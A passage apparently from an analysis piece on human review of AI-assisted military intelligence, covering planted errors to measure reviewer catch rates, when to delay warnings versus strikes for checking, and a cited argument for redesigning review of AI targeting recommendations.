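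Planted errors can also be used to correct the error rate estimated from sampling. In a month, the reviewers might find 16 errors in 900 sampled summaries, or 1.8 per cent. If they catch only 60 per cent of the planted errors, the model's true error rate is about 3 per cent (1.8 / 0.6). Without the planted errors, the commander would take 1.8 per cent as the true rate.

### The cost of delay

Commanders have good reasons to resist extra checks. CSET argues that decision-support software could allow planners to rethink the 72-hour cycle for daily air missions, and a staff that uses the saved time for review may lose the initiative to a faster enemy. Delaying a warning can also get people killed. If the mortar in report 305 is real, nearby troops need to know immediately, and a false alarm would probably do them much less harm than a late warning. The desk should send such warnings at once,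 marked as unchecked, and review them afterwards.

A proposal to bomb the barn needs the opposite rule, because nobody can reverse a mistaken strike. With five supporting reports and two reviewers working in parallel, a full check would take half an hour, a tolerable delay if planners have watched the building for days. If the target may leave in ten minutes, the commander has to choose between acting on unchecked intelligence and letting the target go, and the log should record that choice.

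An article in War on the Rocks argues that current review methods cannot keep up with AI-assisted targeting and that armed forces should redesign them rather than abandon them. It suggests using AI to look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation, but concedes that questioning the AI can use up the time it saves. AI checkers could help reviewers decide where to look, but they are weak at handling missing facts, so they are a poor substitute for someone who reads the report.

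The objection about speed is strongest against a gate that rejects nothing. Such a gate lets every error through with an approval attached, so removing it would save time without reducing safety. The full gate in the plan stops about one wrong summary for every eight hours of staff work. If the planted errors confirm that figure, a commander can weigh those eight hours against the harm a wrong entry in a target file could do.
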